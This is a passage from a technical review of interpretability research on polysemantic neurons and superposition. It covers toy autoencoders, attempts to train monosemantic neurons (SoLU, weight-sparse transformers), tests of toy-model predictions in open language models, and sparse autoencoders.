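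Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for such positions between the weekdays. At an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved a weekday's representation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Moving halfway toward the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

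This fits seven separate features better than a continuous representation of time. But days of the week are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as color for later work. Their result is compatible with the circle coming from correlations, but doesn't show that it does.

### What depended on independence

Several conclusions from networks trained on independent features still hold for networks trained on word statistics. Both kinds of network can store more features than they have dimensions, use a ReLU and a negative bias to remove unwanted readings, and separate their features when they are wide enough. Opposite pairs appeared in the 12-feature control even though its features were correlated. The limit on total capacity also still holds, because it is a property of the weight matrix, regardless of the data.

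Other conclusions depend on the features being independent. When features are correlated, interference isn't always harmful, so a good network doesn't always minimize it. Regular shapes such as pentagons are also no longer special once it helps to place some features close together.

Two measurements also fail. The first counts features by adding up the squared lengths of their directions. For the two words that always occur together, the sum is 1 although both outputs are perfect. For a pure projection onto *m* dimensions, the sum is always *m*, however many words the projection reconstructs. The second measurement tests features one at a time, and "Beatles" shows why this doesn't work.

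The rule that a linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions also fails, because the network can recover more when words are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this linear superposition and treats principal component analysis as a form of it. However, two words that always occur together could be counted as a single feature, which needs only one dimension. The data don't settle how to count them, and whether the layer had fewer dimensions than features depends on the count.

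The researchers call their setting intentionally simple. They haven't worked out mathematically when a network will use helpful interference instead of filtering, and they want to extend the analysis to autoencoders whose two layers have separate weights. They also suggest using the setting to test sparse autoencoders, because the words are known.

Words are a poor substitute for the features of a language model. "March" has one place in the list whether it means a month or a walk, and the list ignores word order. The main network has one small layer and only copies its input. The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer and again found clusters and a circle of months. The transformer has attention and more depth, but its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is still a form of copying.

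The autoencoder's middle layer has no activation function either, so the experiment can't show polysemantic neurons directly. If a layer of real neurons followed the same pattern, words that occur together would tend to activate the same neuron, and features that exclude each other would tend to have opposite effects on a neuron. Neither tendency explains why a neuron in an image classifier would respond positively to both cats and cars, unless the two appear together in photographs more often than people assume.

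## Trying to train polysemanticity away in toy networks and in language models

Researchers can test explanations of polysemanticity by trying to remove it. Making a network's neurons monosemantic should increase its loss if they are polysemantic because there are too few of them to give each feature its own, but not if their polysemanticity is an accident of training. Researchers have tried this in toy networks and in language models, with different results.

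### A toy layer with any number of neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, kept the sparse, independent features of *Toy Models of Superposition* but changed the network. A fixed random matrix *P* compresses 512 features *f* into 64 numbers, and the network receives only those:

*h* = ReLU(*L*₁*Pf* + *b*)

*y* = *L*₂*h*

In the earlier autoencoder, the width of the middle layer set both the size of the bottleneck and the number of neurons. The extra layer separates the two, so the bottleneck stays at 64 dimensions while the layer of neurons can have any width. Most of the experiments used 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, with an average of eight features active at a time. The input is in superposition by design, so the open question is how the neurons handle it.

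Each network was trained on one of three tasks, with squared error as the loss. The feature decoder had to recover all 512 features. The re-projector had to output a different random compression of them. The third network had to recover the features' absolute values.

To score a neuron, the researchers activated each feature alone at strength 1, then divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its positive responses to all the features. A neuron that responds with 1 to one feature and 0.5 to another scores 0.67, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

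### Equal losses, different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues trained the decoder several times, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All the networks reached the same loss, but those trained at higher learning rates had far more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of all the features.

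A shortage of neurons can't explain this, since every network had twice as many neurons as features. Chance collisions at initialization don't fit well either, because they produce neurons with two features, while most of the polysemantic neurons here responded to most features, and the number of polysemantic neurons depended on the learning rate. The cause seems to be which minimum of the loss training finds. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believed that these minima lie in separate valleys, because they would have expected the neurons to change more after the loss leveled off if a path of equal loss connected the minima.

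The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. As in the earlier autoencoders, a negative bias removes small readings, which are probably interference. In one network, the monosemantic neurons did not respond to a feature until its strength reached about 0.4. This threshold fell to about 0.3 when features were a quarter as frequent, which made false readings rarer.

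To test whether the bias affects the outcome, the researchers started the biases at around −1. At that value no neuron fires, and a ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient to train on. They therefore applied a little weight decay to the biases, which moved them toward zero until neurons began to fire, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting decoders were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

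An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well. But the penalty changes the loss that training minimizes, while starting with negative biases changes only the path that training takes. The bias experiment is therefore better evidence that polysemantic neurons weren't necessary in these networks.

On the absolute-value task, more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss, but negative initial biases did not reliably lead to them unless the weight decay was also slow. The researchers thought that this task took longer to learn and that the biases had therefore moved too far by the time the neurons could specialize.

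Density also had the opposite effect to the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where dense features gave clean neurons. In the decoder, neurons became more polysemantic as features became more frequent. Almost no monosemantic neurons were left when about 128 features were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions. The two results are compatible because sparsity lets a network with too few neurons use each one for several features with little interference, but a network whose input is already compressed also needs sparsity to recover individual features.

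### The price of more neurons

Adding neurons lowered the decoder's loss when there were fewer neurons than features. Beyond 512 neurons, the loss barely changed, and adding more mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. The negative start slightly increased the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly decreased it in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues took this as tentative support for the idea that networks become polysemantic to compensate for having too few neurons.

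Each neuron in the decoder has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the number of neurons doubles the computation. The researchers tried to avoid the extra computation by removing connections in a fixed random pattern. Removing even a modest number of connections raised the loss so much that a fully connected layer performed better for the same computation.

They also couldn't explain everything in these networks. Even the cleanest decoders kept some polysemantic neurons: 33 with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Together these neurons compute an almost linear function that raises each feature's output slightly in proportion to its strength. A linear function of 64 inputs can't use more than 64 independent directions, which explains why there are about 64 such neurons but not why their number always exceeds the number of input dimensions.

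The researchers knew every feature and every weight, but they still did not understand the algorithm of the most polysemantic decoders. Finding the right features is therefore not always enough to understand a network.

### A new activation function for language models

Earlier the same year, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to make the neurons of language models cleaner by changing their activation function. Their replacement, SoLU, is

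SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*).

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each number in a list and divides the results by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share, so large values suppress small ones:

| Inputs to four neurons | Outputs of SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

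A strong feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should make training more likely to align features with neurons.

In preliminary experiments, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization after the SoLU restored performance. With this change, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters each performed as well as an ordinary model within about 5% of their size.

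For the main comparison, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading the texts that activated it most. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
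|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the difference at 64 layers amounts to about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggested that larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes, or that the method may work less well in deep models.

### What the normalization lets back in

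The extra normalization makes these percentages hard to interpret. Suppose four neurons receive the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) on one text and (1, 1, 0, 0) on another. SoLU turns these into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the first vector is about seven times as long as the second. Layer normalization then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1) before its learned scaling. These vectors have the same length, so layer normalization can restore a feature spread over several neurons to full strength whenever no strong feature on a single neuron is present.

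The normalization also cancels the softmax's denominator exactly, so training with *x* · *e*ˣ in place of SoLU would give a model with the same outputs. The exponential remains, and it still amplifies large values relative to small ones. But the evaluators looked at the activations before normalization, where the suppressed features are hardest to see.

Elhage and colleagues found signs that features slip through in this way. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations came from unrelated text much more often after normalization than before it. The sorting was informal, and he knew which examples were which.

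A 16-layer model with the normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so some of the improvement seems to come from the normalization.

In a later note, the researchers were also more pessimistic about the test. Strong activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly, and SoLU encourages neurons to be monosemantic at high activations. The absolute-value networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* had already contained neurons that would pass such a test despite responding weakly to other features.

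Performance fell when the researchers suppressed spread-out features and recovered when they allowed those features again. They saw this as "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for superposition in language models. However, they had originally added the normalization to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, so it could have restored performance that way, whatever happened to superposition.

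### Polysemantic neurons where superposition is impossible

Researchers at Anthropic later took the approach to its limit with models in which only one neuron could be active at a time (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). This rules out superposition, because the activations can't be a sum of several overlapping directions, but some neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation is based on the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In an example with four equally common features, A, B, C and D, exactly one is present at a time, and it determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, so it can predict only two sets of probabilities, one for when the neuron fires and one for when it doesn't.

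If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. In the other three quarters of cases, it has to spread its prediction over three tokens, so the loss is ¾ ln 3. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from, and the loss is ln 2. The table adds the squared error of the same predictions, summed over the four tokens:

| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
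|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy favors the polysemantic neuron, while squared error gives a tie.

The tie holds for any number of features, not just four. If the model has narrowed the answer down to *g* equally likely tokens, the squared error is 1 − 1/*g*. A single neuron divides *n* features into two groups, so the average squared error is 1 − 2/*n*, no matter how many features are in each group. Cross-entropy in this example is lowest when the neuron fires half the time, because a neuron that rarely fires provides little information on average.

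The difference grows as features get rarer. With 100 equally common features, a neuron that fires for one of them lowers the cross-entropy from 4.61 to 4.55, while a neuron that fires for 50 of them lowers it to 3.91. The squared error is 0.98 in both cases.

When features differ in frequency, squared error can even be lower for a neuron that represents only one feature. If A is twice as common as each of the other three features, a neuron for A alone gives a squared error of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for a neuron that combines A with one of the others. The cross-entropy is about 0.66 in both cases.

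This explains how toy models trained on squared error could fail to show the problem. In Jermyn and colleagues' decoder, clean and mixed solutions had the same loss, so changing the starting bias was enough to select the clean ones. If the mixed solution has the lower loss, a better starting point may not help, because training can reduce the loss by moving away from the clean solution.

The single neuron in the example is polysemantic because the model has too few neurons and the loss rewards covering more features vaguely over covering one precisely. Forbidding superposition doesn't remove this shortage. Three neurons would be enough for perfect predictions, with one each for A, B and C and no neuron active for D, so the example doesn't show that cross-entropy makes neurons polysemantic when there are plenty of them.

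It also matters that the neuron can only fire or stay silent. A neuron with several levels of activation could fire weakly for A and strongly for B, which would let the model tell them apart. Even so, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture wouldn't produce fully monosemantic language models, and they turned to extracting features after training.

### Removing connections instead of activations

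In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models began with all their connections and lost most of them during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Training therefore influences which connections survive, whereas the toy decoder's pattern of connections was random and fixed.

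A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons or coordinates. The models also had a limit on activations, with about a quarter nonzero at a time, so they differed from a standard transformer in more than their weights.

The models learned from Python code. To compare them with ordinary dense models, the researchers wrote 20 small prediction tasks. For each task, they searched each model for the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything outside it frozen at its average activation. At the same overall loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

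One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head then uses both neurons to find the mark and copy its type to the end of the string.

Whether the second neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on the choice of features. One could describe it as representing a pair of opposite features, like the pairs in the toy autoencoders, but "type of quotation mark" is a natural description that uses only one feature.

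Only some of the nodes were monosemantic across the whole training distribution. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models are still too narrow. Their models have thousands of units per layer, while sparse autoencoders can have millions.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. The researchers had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

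This pattern fits a shortage of dimensions, which extra width should relieve. It isn't proof, because the wider model also has more ways to arrange its connections, which could improve its performance on their own. Sparse weights would also help if features in the residual stream were merely rotated relative to its coordinates. A rotation turns a few connections into many, so limiting connections encourages features to line up with the axes with or without superposition.

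Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. One sparse circuit counted nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, which suggested that it would make mistakes on very long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and passed the change through the map, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

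### Testing single weights and ordinary neurons

Circuits show what a component does in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one purpose across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then checked the rule on new text.

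| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The two story models give the most informative comparison, because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced most weights to zero. The gap between their results is too large to be sampling error. But a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so each one has a smaller effect that is harder to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, which makes it less likely that smaller effects explain the whole gap.

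Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable rule. Some may have a single purpose too complicated for a short rule, so they don't necessarily all serve several unrelated purposes.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how much special training is needed to get small circuits. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, matches verbs to their subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced its behavior almost perfectly, and circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

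Earlier comparisons measured the output of the MLP layer after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap. Part of what looked like a property of dense models therefore came from how researchers measured them. However, a small circuit can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons if each also takes part in other tasks.

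### Why the toy result did not carry over

An intervention can show whether a network could have done without a neuron's mixture of features, which inspecting the trained neuron can't. Jermyn and colleagues kept the data, the number of neurons and the final loss function the same, and obtained monosemantic neurons by changing where training started. For the decoder, this shows that the task did not require the extra polysemantic neurons.

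Removing polysemanticity doesn't identify its cause, though. Sparse weights can separate features whether they shared neurons because of a shortage of neurons, a rotation or chance. The resulting loss of performance is a better clue, but only if the intervention doesn't damage the network in some other way. SoLU without normalization didn't meet that condition, because it also changed the scale of the activations. A stronger test would apply the same restriction to language models whose neuron layers have different widths. If a shortage of neurons is the cause, the loss of performance should shrink as the layers get wider, and by more than the ordinary benefit of a larger model would explain.

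The toy decoder was also an unusually easy case. It had two neurons for every feature, and clean and mixed solutions had the same loss. Language models probably have far more useful features than neurons per layer, and mixing can lower cross-entropy loss when neurons are scarce. The decoder's results suggest that clean neurons would hurt performance under those conditions, because the negative start already performed slightly worse at 256 to 512 neurons.

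## Testing toy-model predictions in open language models

Researchers can also test a toy model without altering any network, by checking its predictions in language models that others have trained and released. The result is evidence about the causes of polysemanticity only if rival explanations predict something different.

### Four observations from 2022

Elhage and colleagues thought the best validation of their toy models was agreement with what researchers had already seen in real networks, and they listed four matches.

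The first prediction is that polysemantic neurons exist. Finding them can't test superposition, because researchers proposed superposition to explain them and every other candidate cause would produce them too.

Clean and polysemantic neurons also often occur in the same layer, as they did in the absolute-value networks. But the same mixture arose by chance in the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The absolute-value networks support a narrower prediction, that the clean neurons represent the most important features. Random pairing wouldn't produce this pattern, because it doesn't depend on the features' importance. Testing the prediction in a real network would require knowing how important each feature is, which nobody does.

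In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues suggest that later layers detect rarer features (a floppy ear is less common than an edge) and that rarer features lead to more superposition. Later layers may also have more features. Under the chance mechanism, doubling the number of features in a layer of the same width would produce about four times as many polysemantic neurons. Observers may also be more likely to miss a real common property among abstract features than among edges.

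Finally, neurons in the first MLP layer of a transformer are often extremely polysemantic, which also matches the toy model. This layer may have to work out which meaning a token has, such as whether "die" is English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Each combination of token and language is very rare, so the toy model predicts a lot of superposition. But a neuron that responds to "die" in all four languages may only be detecting the token, a confounder that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes.

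Polysemanticity increases with depth in the image model but is already extreme in the first MLP layer of language models. Sparsity can explain both patterns if rare features appear late in image models and early in language models. That is plausible, but nobody had measured the sparsity, so the same explanation could have fit the opposite pattern.

Many neurons in language models look interpretable when they fire strongly but respond more weakly to other things. Neurons in the absolute-value networks similarly had one main feature and weaker secondary ones. This resemblance is more informative than the previous one because it doesn't extend to the chance collisions of Lecomte and colleagues, where both features end up with weights of about the same size. Even so, a neuron that detects a single feature imperfectly would also respond weakly to unrelated inputs.

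### Weak and strong superposition

A numerical prediction is a stricter test of a toy model than a qualitative one. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (NeurIPS 2025), Liu, Liu and Gore used the toy autoencoder to predict how a language model's loss falls as its width *m*, the number of dimensions in the residual stream, grows. Loss tends to follow a power law, falling in proportion to 1/*m*ᵃ for some exponent *a*. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the width halves the loss.

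Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in the toy model by adjusting weight decay. Strong decay shrinks the vectors of rare features toward zero, because representing them lowers the loss too little to offset the decay. The network then represents only the most frequent features, with no interference between them. The researchers call this weak superposition, although the ideal case has no superposition. In strong superposition, every feature keeps a vector, and the vectors overlap.

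Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network drops, so it depends on how common those features are. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*². The total frequency of the features beyond the first *m* is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss. If the frequencies fall more slowly, as 1/*i*^1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 29%.

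Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between two vectors is about 1/*m*, so for a wide range of feature frequencies, the loss falls as 1/*m* too.

The two regimes therefore make the same prediction for some data, but probably not for text. The *i*-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*i*, a regularity called Zipf's law. If 50,000 tokens are distributed this way, keeping the 2,000 most common instead of the 1,000 most common lowers the total frequency of the dropped tokens by only about 18%. Strong superposition predicts a 50% drop in loss for the same doubling of width.

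To find out which regime real models are in, Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. An output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary and scores the token by reading the final activations along that vector. The models ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, all tokens had a representation, and the overlaps between their vectors shrank in proportion to 1/*m*. (The Decoder calls the match exact, a claim the paper itself doesn't make.)

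The exponent for the loss was 0.91. Data from Chinchilla, DeepMind's study of how loss depends on model size and training data, gave 0.88. With these exponents, doubling the width lowers by 47% and 46%, respectively, the part of the loss that a larger model can remove. The rest remains because no model can predict text perfectly.

Both figures are much closer to 50% than to 18%, so they count against weak superposition if tokens are the relevant features. But the models differ in depth as well as width. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, while the largest has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Some of the improvement reflected in the exponent may come from the extra depth rather than width.

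In the toy networks of *Emergent phases of superposition*, features outnumbered dimensions on both sides of the critical width. The loss fell as 1/*m* only above that width, where every feature had a vector, and depended only weakly on width below it. An exponent near 1 is therefore evidence that a network represents all its features, but a much smaller exponent would not have refuted superposition.

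*Emergent phases of superposition* also makes a prediction that other theories of scaling may not share. The loss should grow roughly with the square of the number of active features above the critical width, and roughly in proportion to that number below it. The researchers confirmed this in the toy model, but nobody can set the number of active features in ordinary text.

### Random vectors also overlap by 1/*m*

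The squared components of a unit vector (a vector of length 1) add up to 1, so with *m* components they average 1/*m*. A random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared overlap with any other unit vector has the same average as its squared component along an axis, 1/*m*.

At a width of 1,000, the mean squared overlap is 0.001, and a typical overlap is the square root of that, about 0.03. The vectors can't do much better than this if there are many more of them than dimensions. For *n* unit vectors, the mean can't be lower than (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)), a limit known as the Welch bound. The table compares this limit with random vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

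| Width *m* | Typical overlap of random vectors | Mean squared overlap of random vectors | Lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.00100 | 0.00098 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.00025 | 0.00023 |
| 25,000 | 0.006 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |

At a width of 1,000, even a perfect arrangement would lower the mean squared overlap by only 2%. A mean close to 1/*m* does rule out some arrangements, such as all the token vectors lying in a tenth of the dimensions, which would make the mean about ten times as high. But the result doesn't show that training arranged the vectors, because an output layer with random starting weights would also have a vector for every token and a mean squared overlap of 1/*m*.

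The mean can also hide structure, such as the clusters of related words that the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text leads one to expect. If each of the 50,000 tokens overlapped by 0.3 with 20 related tokens, the mean at a width of 1,000 would rise by only about 4%. The forum post *how much superposition is there* gives the full distribution of squared overlaps between random vectors. It implies that the largest overlap between one random vector and 50,000 others is about 0.14, so overlaps of 0.3 would stand out clearly.

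A better test would use a width closer to the size of the vocabulary. With half as many dimensions as tokens, the best arrangement has half the mean squared overlap of a random one. Small models with small vocabularies could reach this ratio with little compute. The Decoder reports that Liu and colleagues also expect the power law to break down once the width equals the vocabulary size, because every token could then have a direction that overlaps with no other. Random vectors would still overlap at that width, so a breakdown there would be evidence that training had arranged the token vectors.

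Features can overlap without interfering. The toy autoencoder uses the same vector to store a feature and to read it back, but a network can use two different ones. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call them the representation vector and the probe vector. Suppose a network stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap by 0.6, but the probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each give 1 for their own feature and 0 for the other. When there are more features than dimensions, some interference has to remain, but the overlaps between the stored directions don't show how much.

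Garg and colleagues also prove that random directions can store many features in a form that linear probes can read. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but roughly with the square of the number active at once. Vectors that overlap like random ones are therefore compatible with an efficient code, but they aren't evidence that training produced one.

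The scaling study also provides no direct evidence about polysemantic neurons. The output layer reads from the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons in the sense used here. GPT-2 has 50,257 token vectors in a 768-dimensional space, so they must overlap. This does not show whether an MLP layer also has too few neurons for the features it computes.

### Nudging the activations

A network that computes with overlapping features has to stop interference from building up from layer to layer. It should therefore generally ignore small disturbances while staying sensitive to real features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the resulting prediction that a push along a feature's direction has more effect than an equally large push along a mixture of two features.

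They applied the pushes to the residual stream after an early layer, usually the second, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Each push turned the activation vector toward a chosen direction without changing its length. Small turns had almost no effect. They recorded how far they had to turn the vector before the effect crossed a threshold, first for each of two directions alone, then for mixtures of both.

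From these measurements they estimated an exponent *p*. Let *x* and *y* be the parts of a push that lie along the two directions, each divided by the push that direction needs on its own. The effect crosses the threshold when

*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1.

If *p* is 2, an even mixture has *x* = *y* = 0.71 and a total length of 1, so it needs the same push as a pure direction. If *p* is 3, *x* and *y* are both 0.79, and the push has to be 12% larger. In the limit as *p* approaches infinity, each part has to cross the threshold by itself, and the push has to be 41% larger.

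An exponent of 2 isn't enough for this kind of error correction, because the response then depends on a weighted sum of squares, which can't favor more directions than the layer has dimensions. If two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive, every mixture of them is just as sensitive.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers used three kinds of candidates. Contrastive directions are differences in average activation between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 of them, covering concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages, and nine programming languages. Other candidates came from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for the directions with the largest downstream effect. The results for the language model Gemma-2-9B were as follows, with the extra push calculated from the mean exponent:

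| Directions | Mean *p* (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 3% |
| Differences of randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | under 1% |

The directions from randomly paired texts are the strictest control, because they differ from the contrastive directions only in having no concept in common. The gap between these two groups is clear, but the evidence for the MELBO directions is much weaker. All the differences in the required push are small.

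The contrastive result also held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and several changes to the layers, texts, thresholds and measures. It fell steadily to about 2 as the researchers rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones.

To check the method on known features, the researchers applied it to a toy network that removes noise from inputs with two active features. The network had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Its weights were random rather than trained, and they tuned only two scaling factors. Along the true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features (1 is a perfect match), it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

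The values in language models could therefore come from a stronger effect measured along slightly wrong directions. This also makes the prediction hard to refute, because an exponent of 2 could have meant that the models have no such error correction, or only that the researchers had chosen poor candidate directions.

An exponent above 2 doesn't require superposition either. The exponent would be well above 2 in a layer with one neuron for each feature, and no more features than dimensions, if each neuron stayed inactive until its feature exceeded a threshold. A push divided between two features could leave both neurons inactive, although the same push along either feature alone would activate one. To show that superposition is involved, researchers would have to find more favored directions than the residual stream has dimensions, but the experiment tested 33 contrastive directions in a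 space of several thousand dimensions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer other interpretations. The models may have learned a general robustness to small disturbances, unrelated to error correction. Or normal activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may push stray activations back toward it. They argue that the difference between candidates and controls would remain under any of these interpretations. In preliminary experiments, they also looked for features by searching for directions with a high exponent. Some of the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent appears to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

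### How far the tests reach

The 2022 matches support only the first of the three kinds of conclusion (possibility, dependence and attribution), and the toy models had already established possibility on their own. The scaling study comes closer to showing dependence, but it relates width to loss rather than to polysemanticity, and the open models differ in more than width. The perturbation experiment supports a possibility in real language models, since they respond selectively to candidate features, as computing in superposition would require. Attributing polysemantic neurons to a shortage of dimensions would take evidence about the neurons themselves, which neither the token vectors nor the perturbations of the residual stream provide.

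## Extracting features from trained language models, and the controls

In a trained network, researchers have to find the features before they can study how neurons share them. They can start with features they expect and look for the neurons involved, or use an algorithm to find candidate features in the activations. Either approach may produce convincing features for reasons unrelated to superposition.

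### Looking for expected features

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) labeled text for more than 100 features they expected to find, such as its language or the part of speech of each word. For each feature, they trained a sparse probe, a classifier that predicts the label from at most *k* neurons of one MLP layer. If one neuron is enough, the network may have a neuron for that feature. If the probe needs several neurons, and each also responds to unrelated things, the feature may be in superposition.

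In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, early layers seemed to represent many features through combinations of polysemantic neurons. Middle layers had neurons that each seemed to represent a single broad property, such as text being in French. Weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers has much more superposition than the rest.

The choice of labels is a confounder here. Suppose a neuron fires on all 50 politicians' names in a text and on 200 other words, so only 20% of the words it fires on are politicians' names. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may respond to politics in general. Gurnee and colleagues point out this ambiguity and consider firm conclusions about monosemanticity out of reach. Even without superposition, a probe would need several neurons if the features were rotated relative to the neurons.

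### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes the activations *x* of one layer in a finished network and computes

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x′* = *Df* + *b*.

The encoder subtracts a constant vector *b*, multiplies the result by a matrix *E*, adds a bias *c* and applies a ReLU. This gives a list *f* of non-negative numbers, usually many more than the layer has neurons. The decoder multiplies each column of a matrix *D* by its number in *f*, sums the results and adds *b* back. Each column of *D* is a direction in the layer's activation space, which researchers interpret as a feature.

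Training minimizes the average of

|*x* − *x′*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

over many inputs. The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most of *f* at zero. The columns of *D* have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could evade the penalty by making the columns longer and the numbers in *f* smaller.

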